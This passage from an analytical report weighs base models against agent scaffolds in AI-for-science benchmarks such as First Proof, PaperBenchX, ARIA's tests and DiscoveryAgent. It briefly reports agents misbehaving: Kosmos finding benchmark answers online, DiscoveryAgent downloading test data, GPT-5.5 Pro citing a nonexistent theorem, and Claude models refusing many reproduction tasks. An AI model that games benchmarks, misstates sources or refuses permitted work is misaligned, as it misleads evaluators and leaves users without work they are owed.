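The models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and GPT-OSS-120b. Each worked in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, it makes its requests in a fixed format that the software reads separately. The scaffolds were otherwise nearly the same.

To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave every model exam questions in each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. They estimated the models' abilities from the answers using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability *1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*, where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong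 models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together, using all the right and wrong answers.

They then used these abilities to predict how often each agent succeeded at the actual tasks, along with the domain, the breadth of the problem, the scaffold, the length of the tool descriptions and the individual task. They fitted eight versions of this statistical model and chose the one that best predicted held-out results. In that version, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the domain and breadth of the problem for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. The scaffold's share was tiny in the other seven versions too.

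The 41.4% reflects both differences between models and how much better models reason in some domains than in others, because the researchers estimated ability separately for each domain. Still, the gaps between models were large. On the simplest version of the ion problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60 with ReAct and 0.56 with tool calling, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 with both.

### How the agents used evidence

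Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how the agents reached their answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in a sample of the ReAct runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence and so on, and mark which steps depended on which. Experts who reviewed 25 of these runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

In 68% of runs, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of runs, and it backed a hypothesis with several independent tests in only 7%.

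In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and proposed an ester. A simulation showed that the ester would produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote that the molecule was not this ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the ester as its final answer.

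The 68% is the share of runs in which the pattern appears at all, not the share of evidence the agents ignored. A careful chemist who ordered ten measurements and used nine might count too. The 26% is more worrying, at least in domains where the agent has to find out something it doesn't know.

The researchers then took tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, replayed part of an earlier run, and let the agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself. When the task was to train a program to predict a material's properties, the first step or two of a successful run was enough to improve the results. When the task was to identify a molecule or ions, early steps barely helped, and the agent improved only after receiving all but the last step or two. Late steps from a failed run cut the success rate in these domains to 12% or less.

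Ríos-García and colleagues describe replaying the start of a good run as an extreme form of scaffolding, and conclude that scaffolds alone cannot repair the way these models reason. The result seems to support a narrower conclusion, because replaying gives the agent some good reasoning to continue, but a scaffold could also have a second agent compare every proposed molecule with the spectrum and reject those that don't fit. The damage from failed runs suggests that software could also help by recognising a bad line of reasoning, deleting it and starting again. The researchers tested neither approach, and they say that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve, not what is achievable in general.

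They also found that the higher-scoring models had more knowledge and followed procedures more accurately, but organised their reasoning in much the same way as the lower-scoring ones. This would be a reason to doubt that scale alone would fix the problem, since a larger model could get more answers right while handling evidence just as badly.

The detailed figures are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120b. But it also left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120b. Claude used more tools, which gave it more chances to do both. An accompanying passage gives the rate of revision as only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which doesn't match the table. The three models also differ in age and training as well as size, so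 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. These figures give some reason, though a fairly weak one, to doubt that higher scores will bring better scientific habits.

### How the same systems can give opposite shares

Suppose there are three models and three scaffolds, and an agent's score is the points from its model plus the points from its scaffold. The old model contributes 20 points, the new one 50 and the newest 54. A basic scaffold adds nothing, a slightly different one adds 4 points, and an elaborate one adds 30.

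| | Basic scaffold | Slightly different scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 24 | 50 |
| New model | 50 | 54 | 80 |
| Newest model | 54 | 58 | 84 |

One team compares the old and new models in the first two scaffolds and reports that the model explains 98% of the variation and the scaffold 2%. The models differ by 30 points and the scaffolds by 4. The percentages are shares of variance, which for two equally common values is the square of half the gap between them, so the models contribute 15² = 225 and the scaffolds 2² = 4.

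Another team compares the new and newest models, each in the basic and elaborate scaffolds. In this comparison the models differ by 4 points and the scaffolds by 30, so the scaffold explains 98% of the variance. Both teams calculated correctly, using systems from the same table.

Someone who has the new model in the basic scaffold, and can't get a better model, would gain 30 points by switching to the elaborate scaffold. The gain is the same whichever team's percentages they have read. The first team could not have found this out, because it never tried the elaborate scaffold.

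Ríos-García and colleagues were in a similar position to the first team. Their models came from different generations, while their two scaffolds differed mainly in the format required for the model's requests. Neither scaffold made a separate plan, summarised earlier work or used several agents, and each agent was limited to 20 to 40 model calls per task.

Even so, the scaffold made an enormous difference to one of the models. In building catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.00 with ReAct and 1.00 with tool calling. Averaging the study's scores over all 17 combinations of domain and breadth, with equal weight for each, gives:

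| Model | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS-120b was by far the worst of the three models with ReAct, but it beat GPT-4o with tool calling. The 1.5% doesn't reflect this because all eight versions of the statistical model assume that a scaffold has the same effect on every language model. If a scaffold greatly helps one model and slightly hurts the other two, its estimated effect is small.

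The cause seems to have been formatting errors. About 41% of GPT-OSS-120b's runs contained malformed responses, such as ones missing a closing tag, and the researchers deliberately did not add software to repair them or ask the model to try again. So part of the apparent difference between models comes from how well they follow a particular format, and a modest amount of programming could probably reduce that part.

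### Evidence from other comparisons

Programming agents provide a wider range of scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes it very hard to tell whether a good result came from the model or its scaffold. When Bulut kept only the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare them, the shares became 81%, 14% and 5%. On another programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

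This is better evidence that the model usually matters more, at least in programming and across the models of the past three years. The exact shares are uncertain. For the 35 runs, the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a similar analysis of agent leaderboards, also reports a small scaffold effect, but that estimate was among those that changed most, in relative terms, when parts of the data were left out.

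A factor with a small share can still have a useful effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving some problem. If Bulut's estimates for the 35 runs are right, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to about 72%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%. People who can get the better model should do so, but the 22 percentage points from a better scaffold are a large gain for those who can't.

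The best scaffold for one model may be a poor one for another. In Bulut's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with an agent built by the company EPAM, solving 53% of the problems. GPT-4o solved only 26% with that agent, against 38% or 39% with two other scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap on simulated customer-service tasks, where GPT-4o solved 67% with tool calling and 40% with ReAct. ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models in that test. The gap is only four tasks out of 15, but it is a reason for caution about a study that used ReAct for half its scaffolds.

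In contrast to the 1.5% figure, the most recent comparison on scientific tasks suggests that the scaffold can matter more than the model. *DeltaScience* (2026), published in November, tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold on 65 tasks from active research and industry, such as reconstructing the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor. Each combination tried every task five times. The model HY4 scored 27.3 out of 100 in one scaffold and 38.3 in another, a difference of 11 points. Replacing GPT-6.2 Sol with the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in the same scaffold raised the score by only about 5 points, from 56.0 to 61.3.

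These researchers conclude that changing the scaffold mattered more than changing the model, but they compared a narrow range of models. GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra are two versions of the same generation, much like the new and newest models in the invented table. HY4 in its better scaffold was still 23 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and although their scaffolds also differed, the model very likely accounts for some of that gap. The 11-point gain is more useful evidence than the ranking because it shows that a scaffold can raise a current model's score on realistic scientific tasks by about two-fifths, though only for one model and one pair of scaffolds.

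*DeltaScience* also reports that always choosing the best of the 11 systems for each task would raise the score from 61.3 to 69.6. Doing this in practice would require a very good way of knowing which system to trust, but no new model.

### What DiscoveryAgent's design adds

Builders of AI scientists often credit their results to the system's design. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between choosing a hypothesis and testing it. A "director" model sends instructions to other agents that write code or search the literature. After each round, the system merges the results into a written memory, and a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. Software saves every step so that separate "audit agents" can later trace a claim to the analysis behind it.

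The researchers compared DiscoveryAgent with Kosmos, AutoDiscovery, AI-Scientist-v2 and ordinary coding agents. In the first test, each system had to build a program that sorted variable stars into seven types. DiscoveryAgent's program had a balanced accuracy of 86.2%. Kosmos's program was next at 85.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A coding agent that the researchers repeatedly told to continue produced a program that reached 84.1%, and a program based on expert-designed features reached 83.6%.

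This comparison did not hold the base model constant. DiscoveryAgent used Claude Opus 4.6 as its director and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write and run code. Kosmos and AutoDiscovery ran on their developers' web services, with whatever models those services used, and Queen and colleagues could not match the computing resources. AI-Scientist-v2 scored only 63.4%, but it did not use the data it was given and often built its methods on synthetic data. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform with a sensible scaffold.

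The second test, predicting how mutations affect proteins, allows a better comparison because five of the systems used Claude 4.6 models. The score is the median correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| System | Model that wrote and ran the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent, with a scientist choosing hypotheses | Opus 4.6, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.551 |
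| DiscoveryAgent on its own | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.531 |
| Coding agent, told repeatedly to continue | Opus 4.6 | 0.530 |
| Coding agent, told repeatedly to continue | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 |
| Coding agent, one prompt | Opus 4.6 | −0.096 |

With one prompt, Opus 4.6 produced a predictor slightly worse than guessing. When told to keep going, the same model scored 0.530, ranking fifth among 113 methods, most of them developed by human researchers. DiscoveryAgent, which has a far more elaborate design, did not do detectably better when it worked without a scientist. So in this test, nearly all the gain from the surrounding software came from its simplest part, giving the model more turns. However, each result comes from a single project, and the one-prompt result may have been bad luck.

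Adding a scientist did bring a significant improvement, but the two versions of DiscoveryAgent used different models to run the code and had different research budgets, so Queen and colleagues say the advantage can't be attributed to the scientist alone. They also did not remove parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, because that would have cost too much.

The design seems to have helped more with checking than with predicting. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the star-sorting work of DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a coding agent, altered 25 of them, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones using each system's records. With DiscoveryAgent's records, it scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means finding every altered claim with no false alarms. It scored lower with the other systems' records, partly because the relevant numbers were scattered or hard to find. With no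 records, it scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims. Since the same model did the checking each time, this is good evidence that how a scaffold keeps its records can make errors much easier to find.

Kosmos has no score in the protein test because it found the benchmark's answers online. DiscoveryAgent also downloaded test data during an early run, but an audit agent identified the round when this happened. The researchers went back to the point before that round, tightened the controls and continued.

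A scaffold may also lead a model to hypotheses that it rarely produces when asked directly. In a project on autoimmune disease, DiscoveryAgent and a computational biologist studied an experiment that reduced the activity of thousands of genes in immune cells, one gene at a time. After several ideas failed, they arrived at "relay genes", which many other genes influence and which in turn influence many others. The odds that a relay gene had a known link to autoimmune disease were 2.4 times those of other genes. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for 100 hypotheses about the same data in an ordinary coding agent, only one involved genes that both influence and are influenced by many others, and its specific prediction turned out to be unsupported. The biologist's guidance must have helped DiscoveryAgent reach the idea, but the repeated testing probably did too.

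The system still needed a lot of correction. In the same project, it treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters, which made one round's conclusion worthless. An economist who used it had to keep stopping it from making causal claims. These mistakes fit what Ríos-García and colleagues found. A scaffold can help people catch such errors without making the model less likely to make them.

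### Changing how models are trained

Some researchers think that neither larger models nor better scaffolds will produce an AI system that can do natural science on its own. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem starts with the training data. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and they omit much of a laboratory's practical knowledge, such as which published recipes need adjustments that nobody has written down. Training on more papers would therefore not fill these gaps.

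Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, which may push the models towards familiar ideas. A scaffold can have several agents criticise and rank a model's ideas, but the agents can only choose among ideas that the model has produced.

Bisht and colleagues tested for this narrowing by asking 12 models from four providers to suggest hypotheses that would extend 102 papers in materials science and biology. They measured how similar the suggestions were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials science papers, similarity averaged 0.72 between suggestions from the same model and 0.64 between suggestions from different providers. For the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. In materials science, ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten suggestions from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

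So asking several companies' models for ideas adds less variety than one might hope, but the experiment doesn't show why. Ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might also overlap a good deal, since the paper limits which extensions make sense. The overlap could also come from the models having learned from much the same literature, rather than from training on people's preferences. Bisht and colleagues say only that their result is consistent with preference training being the cause.

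They also cite the 41.4% and 1.5% figures as evidence that scaffolds can't close the gap. Repeating these figures adds no independent support, and Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan worked on both this paper and the earlier study. Their argument about missing data is stronger because it doesn't depend on those percentages. They point to a 2016 experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

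That example also suggests a way round the problem without a new general model, because a frozen language model could use a specialised scientific model like the 2016 system as a tool. Other remedies that Bisht and colleagues propose would also leave the weights unchanged. They want agents to keep an explicit record of how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis, which the scaffold can handle, and to register hypotheses publicly before testing them, which is a matter for scientific institutions. But they also want developers to train models against scientific simulators and to change the training that narrows the models' ideas, both of which would produce a new general model.

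Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that today's systems are good at solving a problem once people have chosen the question, the variables and the test of success, but much weaker when one of these is wrong. For example, if two theories predict the same result for every available measurement, searching the existing data won't decide between them, and somebody has to think of a different measurement. Yang and colleagues want to train systems on such decisions, including when to abandon a question or look for a missing variable, and to judge the systems by whether they get better at later investigations.

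Yang and colleagues define a "discovery foundation model" as a whole system made up of the model, its memory, its tools, its ways of checking results and any people who take part. Their own design, Zetema, keeps a revisable record of the investigation and saves lessons that hold up so later projects can use them. All of this could run on frozen weights, so a discovery foundation model need not be a new foundation model in the ordinary sense. Their main practical example, a drug-discovery system called GALILEO, used laboratory results over five rounds to change its designs and work out a reusable design rule. It works in a single domain, and they don't present it as proof that the general approach works.

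Whether this third view implies a need for better foundation models therefore depends on the remedy. The fixed-model condition allows better memory, records and specialised tools, but not training a model to choose questions, use evidence and revise its beliefs across the sciences. That training is meant to improve general reasoning, so it counts as changing the foundation model even if the new model is no larger. In that sense, these researchers think autonomous discovery in the natural sciences needs better foundation models. But they would not expect a larger next release to help much unless its developer had also changed what it was trained to do.

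## Which research tasks do newer models do better?

A December 2025 study supports doubts that the next model release will do much for science. Song and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, a set of 1,125 questions from 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts described work from their own projects, then wrote questions that somebody doing that work would have to answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* gives the average accuracy as 0.489 for GPT-4o, 0.627 for o3 and 0.658 for GPT-5. Accuracy therefore rose by about 14 percentage points from GPT-4o to o3, but by only about three from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in eight of the scenarios.

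Timing explains part of this slowdown. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, but GPT-5 less than four months after o3. Still, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high barely improved its accuracy. Switching to another company's model would not have helped much on the hardest questions either, because the leading models tended to give the same wrong answers.

The average also obscures large differences between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning syntheses, which means working backwards from a molecule to a way of making it. It scored 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. In a project that needs both, the weaker ability would limit a chemist's progress.

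The newest models in that study date from autumn 2025, so it can't show whether the slowdown lasted. Tests of 2026 models on other tasks suggest it did not last in mathematics. Gains in other fields are more uneven.

### Proofs that nobody had published

The First Proof project collects statements that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, so a model can't have read the proofs during training. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten in February 2026 and let anyone try to prove them (*First Proof*, 2026). Aletheia is a Google DeepMind agent, built on Gemini Deep Think, that writes, checks and revises proofs (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Feng and colleagues (2026) report that it solved six of the ten.

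That six is hard to compare with later scores because the organisers did not grade the first batch or control how much help people gave their systems. OpenAI called its attempt "a fast sprint" and said that people had chosen the best of a few answers for some problems.

The later rounds were much stricter. For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every system themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, with no human help. At least two specialists judged each anonymous solution as they would a journal submission, and it passed if it needed at most minor corrections. The third batch, in October, used another ten problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages, up from eight. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose a system points, and an average of 0.5 counted as a pass.

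Two entrants took part in both rounds. One was OpenAI's best available model, queried once per problem. The other was ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that calls that model and several others many times. First Proof (2026) gives their results and costs in its October press release.

| Entrant | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, one query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10, for $117 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10, for $36 |
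| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

The June figures are slightly uncertain. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the scaffold's developers, reports that ProofCouncil solved six problems and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four, but it seems to leave out the tenth problem. If both systems solved that one, the two sets of figures agree.

The newer model solved two more problems than the older one, both alone and inside ProofCouncil, and cost less. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Each batch had only ten problems, so a difference of two could well be due to one batch being easier.

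The scores may also understate progress. Before the June round, the contributors tried their problems on several strong models, including GPT-5.5 at its high settings, with a 30-minute limit. None of those models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. If the organisers screened the October problems similarly with newer models, as they had planned, even an unchanged score would have meant some progress.

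The table is fairly encouraging for anyone limited to an older model. In June, ProofCouncil, an elaborate scaffold using mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, solved as many problems as GPT-6 Astra solved alone in October. The scaffold made up for roughly four months of model development, but it cost about 90 times as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone, and the two were tested on different problems.

A scaffold can also reduce the number of problems a model solves. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved four problems, while the model alone solved seven. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three with Claude Opus 5.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege declined to answer five of the problems, so it was right on three of the five it attempted. Declining to answer is useful because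 it leaves mathematicians with five fewer proofs to read.

The fifth entrant used Kimi K3, an open model that anyone can download, and solved no problems. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. If "existing models" means those no company can withdraw, mathematicians would be starting with considerably less capable models.

The June solutions often gave great detail on the routine steps and little on the hard ones. One problem, from the geometer Larry Guth, concerned how a map between four-dimensional boxes can stretch areas. GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. That theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it does not appear in the paper. However, one system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about random heat flow, which had taken the human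 authors four or five weeks to solve.

By October, the models were much better at citing other work, but referees still found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. ProofCouncil raised this to seven. Its writing was still poor, with a third of its solutions getting a negative average score for exposition. Correctness seems to be improving faster than citation and exposition, which let other mathematicians check and use a proof.

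Some mathematical benchmarks can no longer measure much further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from Epoch AI. A later model could score at most two percentage points higher on that tier, even if it were much better at mathematics.

### Finding rules by experiment

In much of science, a researcher must decide what to measure before solving a problem, whereas a proof problem comes with everything needed to solve it. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built a test of this in which every model works in the same scaffold. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the test's five simulated worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth, so recalling a textbook doesn't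 help.

The scaffold, called Albert, gives one model several roles. An Explorer makes initial observations with the world's instruments. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. When the notes get too long, a Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours, until the Director submits a theory. Other models then count how many of the rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

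Scores rose clearly with release date, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Rowstron and Chadha see a significant increase in the six months before June 2026. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any other world, and some rules in those worlds were not found by any model. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules.

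This is some of the best evidence that newer models are better at investigating, because the scaffold stayed the same. It also suggests that the poor use of evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 models may not be permanent. But the scoring is generous. Each model had three runs in each world, and only its best run counted. The scoring also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model that submitted three correct rules and two false ones scored the same as one that submitted only the three correct ones. A scientist who didn't already know the rules would still have to work out which run was best and which rules were false.

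In a second ARIA test, the agent had to find a good mixture of 40 compounds from noisy measurements, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered its score. Rowstron and Chadha ran two GPT and two Gemini models 50 times in each of several set-ups. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, ahead of the newer but lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 also used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

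The Gemini models tended to write large optimisation programs, which often ran out of time or memory. The GPT models made small changes to their best mixture so far and stopped earlier. Rowstron and Chadha attributed the difference mostly to how well each model's search method suited the budget, and less to which model was smarter. An agent that is careless with experiments does little harm in a simulation, but in a laboratory it could use up a year's supplies.

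### Reproducing a published result

Reproducing a paper should be easier than making a discovery, since the answer is already known. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns 93 published papers into tasks in electromagnetics, photonics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. An agent receives the paper and specialist software, such as an antenna simulator. It must rebuild a key computational experiment and submit a program that runs it from start to finish.

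The researchers then delete the agent's outputs and rerun its program from scratch, so that only newly produced evidence counts. They score that evidence against a hidden list of requirements, with a median of 38 per task. The modelling score measures whether the agent set up the right physical system, the execution score measures whether the software ran properly, and the validation score measures whether the results support the paper's claim. An overall score above 90% counts as a full reproduction.

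| Model | Overall score | Full reproductions | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9 of 93 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 of 93 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |

GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher overall than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold. Nearly all the improvement was in validation, while execution got slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra also worked almost twice as long on each task, six hours compared with a little over three, which may account for some of the gain. The two Claude models scored almost the same. They refused 13 and 11 tasks respectively, and the software passed those to the weaker Claude Opus 5, so about an eighth of each score comes from Opus 5's work.

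Scores depended far more on the research field than on the model's generation. Across all ten models in the study, the average score was 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. Of the 93 papers, 71 were not fully reproduced by any model. On a task about guiding light from a fibre into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 42% for validation. Its simulation ran, but the results did not establish what the paper claimed.

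Validation is therefore improving, but from a low level. This is a problem for running simulations with an unsupervised agent, because a program can run and print plausible numbers even when it models the wrong system.

### Improving on a published method

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) introduces Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 AI research papers that agents have converted into runnable tasks. In one mode, a model receives the paper's method and tries to improve it. In the other, it sees only the problem and has to design a method from scratch. Hidden test data help to catch methods that work only on the examples the model could see.

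Papers measure success in different units, so Lu and colleagues put them on a common scale. A model's score on a paper is *100 × Σ wδ / (σb)*, where *δ* is the model's gain over the paper's method on one measure, *w* is that measure's weight, *σ* is how much a reference group of current models varied on it, and *b* is a constant that makes the group's average absolute score 100. A score of 0 means the model matched the paper's method, and a negative score means it did worse.

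Sixteen models, including older and newer ones from five companies, attempted ten of the cheaper tasks. The newest models did not always do best. Claude Fable 5 ranked first at improving existing methods, ahead of its successor, Fable 5.1. Those two models also took the top two places at designing methods from scratch, followed by GLM 5.2, an open model, with GPT-6 Astra fourth or lower. Each model attempted each task only once in each mode, and places this close could easily change in another round. But the two rankings differed a good deal, which suggests that improving a method and inventing one are partly separate abilities.

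The models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they could see it and in 74% when they could not. Lu and colleagues overstate the second result when they say that frontier models can "surpass the human researchers 74% of the time." To keep costs down, the tasks often use a smaller version of the original experiment. One paper's image classifier, for example, learns 50 kinds of object instead of the full set. The human researchers probably never tuned their method for the smaller version, whereas the models spent hours tuning theirs for it. The papers date from January 2025 to early 2026, so some models may also have been trained on them, or on later work that improved on them.

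Agents that worked longer didn't tend to score higher. Computing time and the number of turns each explained 2% or less of the variation in scores. This is consistent with the gains from repeated attempts on a frozen model, because a long run may mean the agent is still working on a bad idea, while a new attempt lets it try a different one.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small 2025 model, Qwen3-8B, to propose research ideas, using records of the larger models' attempts and the measured results of earlier ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol then carried out its ideas on ten new papers. The median score rose from 41 before training to 106 after, about the level of the current models in the reference group. The sample is very small, with one idea per paper, and the stronger model did all the implementation. Still, the result suggests that a small, older model trained in a particular field might supply good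 ideas for a well-defined problem, without the need for a new general model.

### Longer tasks and consistent answers

The largest recent gain was at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, compared with only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

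OpenAI's staff chose to give these tasks to the agents. Over seven months, the staff probably learned which tasks suited the agents, and the scaffolds probably improved too. So the doubling measures the combined effect of the models, the scaffolds and the choice of tasks, and it is unclear how much of it came from the models.

A small improvement at each step can also be enough to double the success rate on a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 92.9% of the time will finish the task about 23% of the time (0.929²⁰ ≈ 0.23). To finish it 46% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right 96.2% of the time. Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so the true relationship is looser, but a small gain in reliability can still look like a big gain in ability on long tasks.

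Reliability remains a problem even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

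A model that always failed the same 3% of questions, in every variant, would still score 97% on the stricter test, while one that failed a random 3% each time would score 86% over five tries. Many of the errors therefore probably fall on questions that the models usually get right. For users of a frozen model, asking several times and taking the most common answer should help.

Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text, and visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Language models can do a great deal of mathematics without images, but a biologist's evidence is often a microscope image, and a model that misreads it will base its reasoning on wrong facts.

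In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) used a stricter standard. It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index would have been a poor guide to which model did better on these tasks.

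In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An agent with this bias can't safely verify its own work, even if its users pay for more attempts.

Epoch's result is compatible with OpenAI's 46% because a researcher may be satisfied when an agent has run the right experiment overnight, while an employer who has to publish the report also cares whether it leads with the right finding. Epoch tested only recent models, so its results can't show whether models are getting better at judging which finding to lead with.

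### Choosing what to work on

In nearly all of these tests, somebody else had chosen the problem and decided what would count as success. Abouzaid and colleagues, who organised First Proof, consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as writing proofs, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do this. Their entrants also knew that every problem had a fairly short solution. A mathematician who chooses an open problem has no such assurance, and may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false.

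One of their problems, which comes closer to an open question, was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses holds. The human authors proved it for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by noticing a connection with an unsolved conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved the inequality for other values, including a family that seems to be new, and the referees passed its solution. The pass doesn't show which partial answer is more useful or which would lead to the next theorem.

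Models that score higher on questions don't reliably do better on whole projects either, so a benchmark gain can overstate or understate what a model adds to a discovery. Song and colleagues also had models work through eight projects, proposing hypotheses and revising them after seeing results. Models that had scored well on questions about planning syntheses proposed routes that did not work. But GPT-5 and two other models found the best transition-metal complexes among millions of candidates, despite having done badly on questions about such complexes.

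Newer models have improved most clearly on tasks with a definite target, such as proving a given statement or finding the rules of a small artificial world. A freeze on model development would therefore hold back these tasks most, but they are also where repeated attempts and good scaffolds help older models most. Even the best models are still inconsistent and weak at visual perception, and hardly anyone has measured whether newer ones choose better problems. If they don't, a freeze would have little effect on problem selection for now, because people would have to keep doing it either way.

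## Which discoveries had to wait for a newer model?

Some discoveries that companies announce as the work of a new model didn't have to wait for it, because an older model could have made them if somebody had asked or had paid for enough attempts. Models and discoveries both have dates, so the record of discoveries is a natural experiment, in which ordinary events take the place of a controlled trial.

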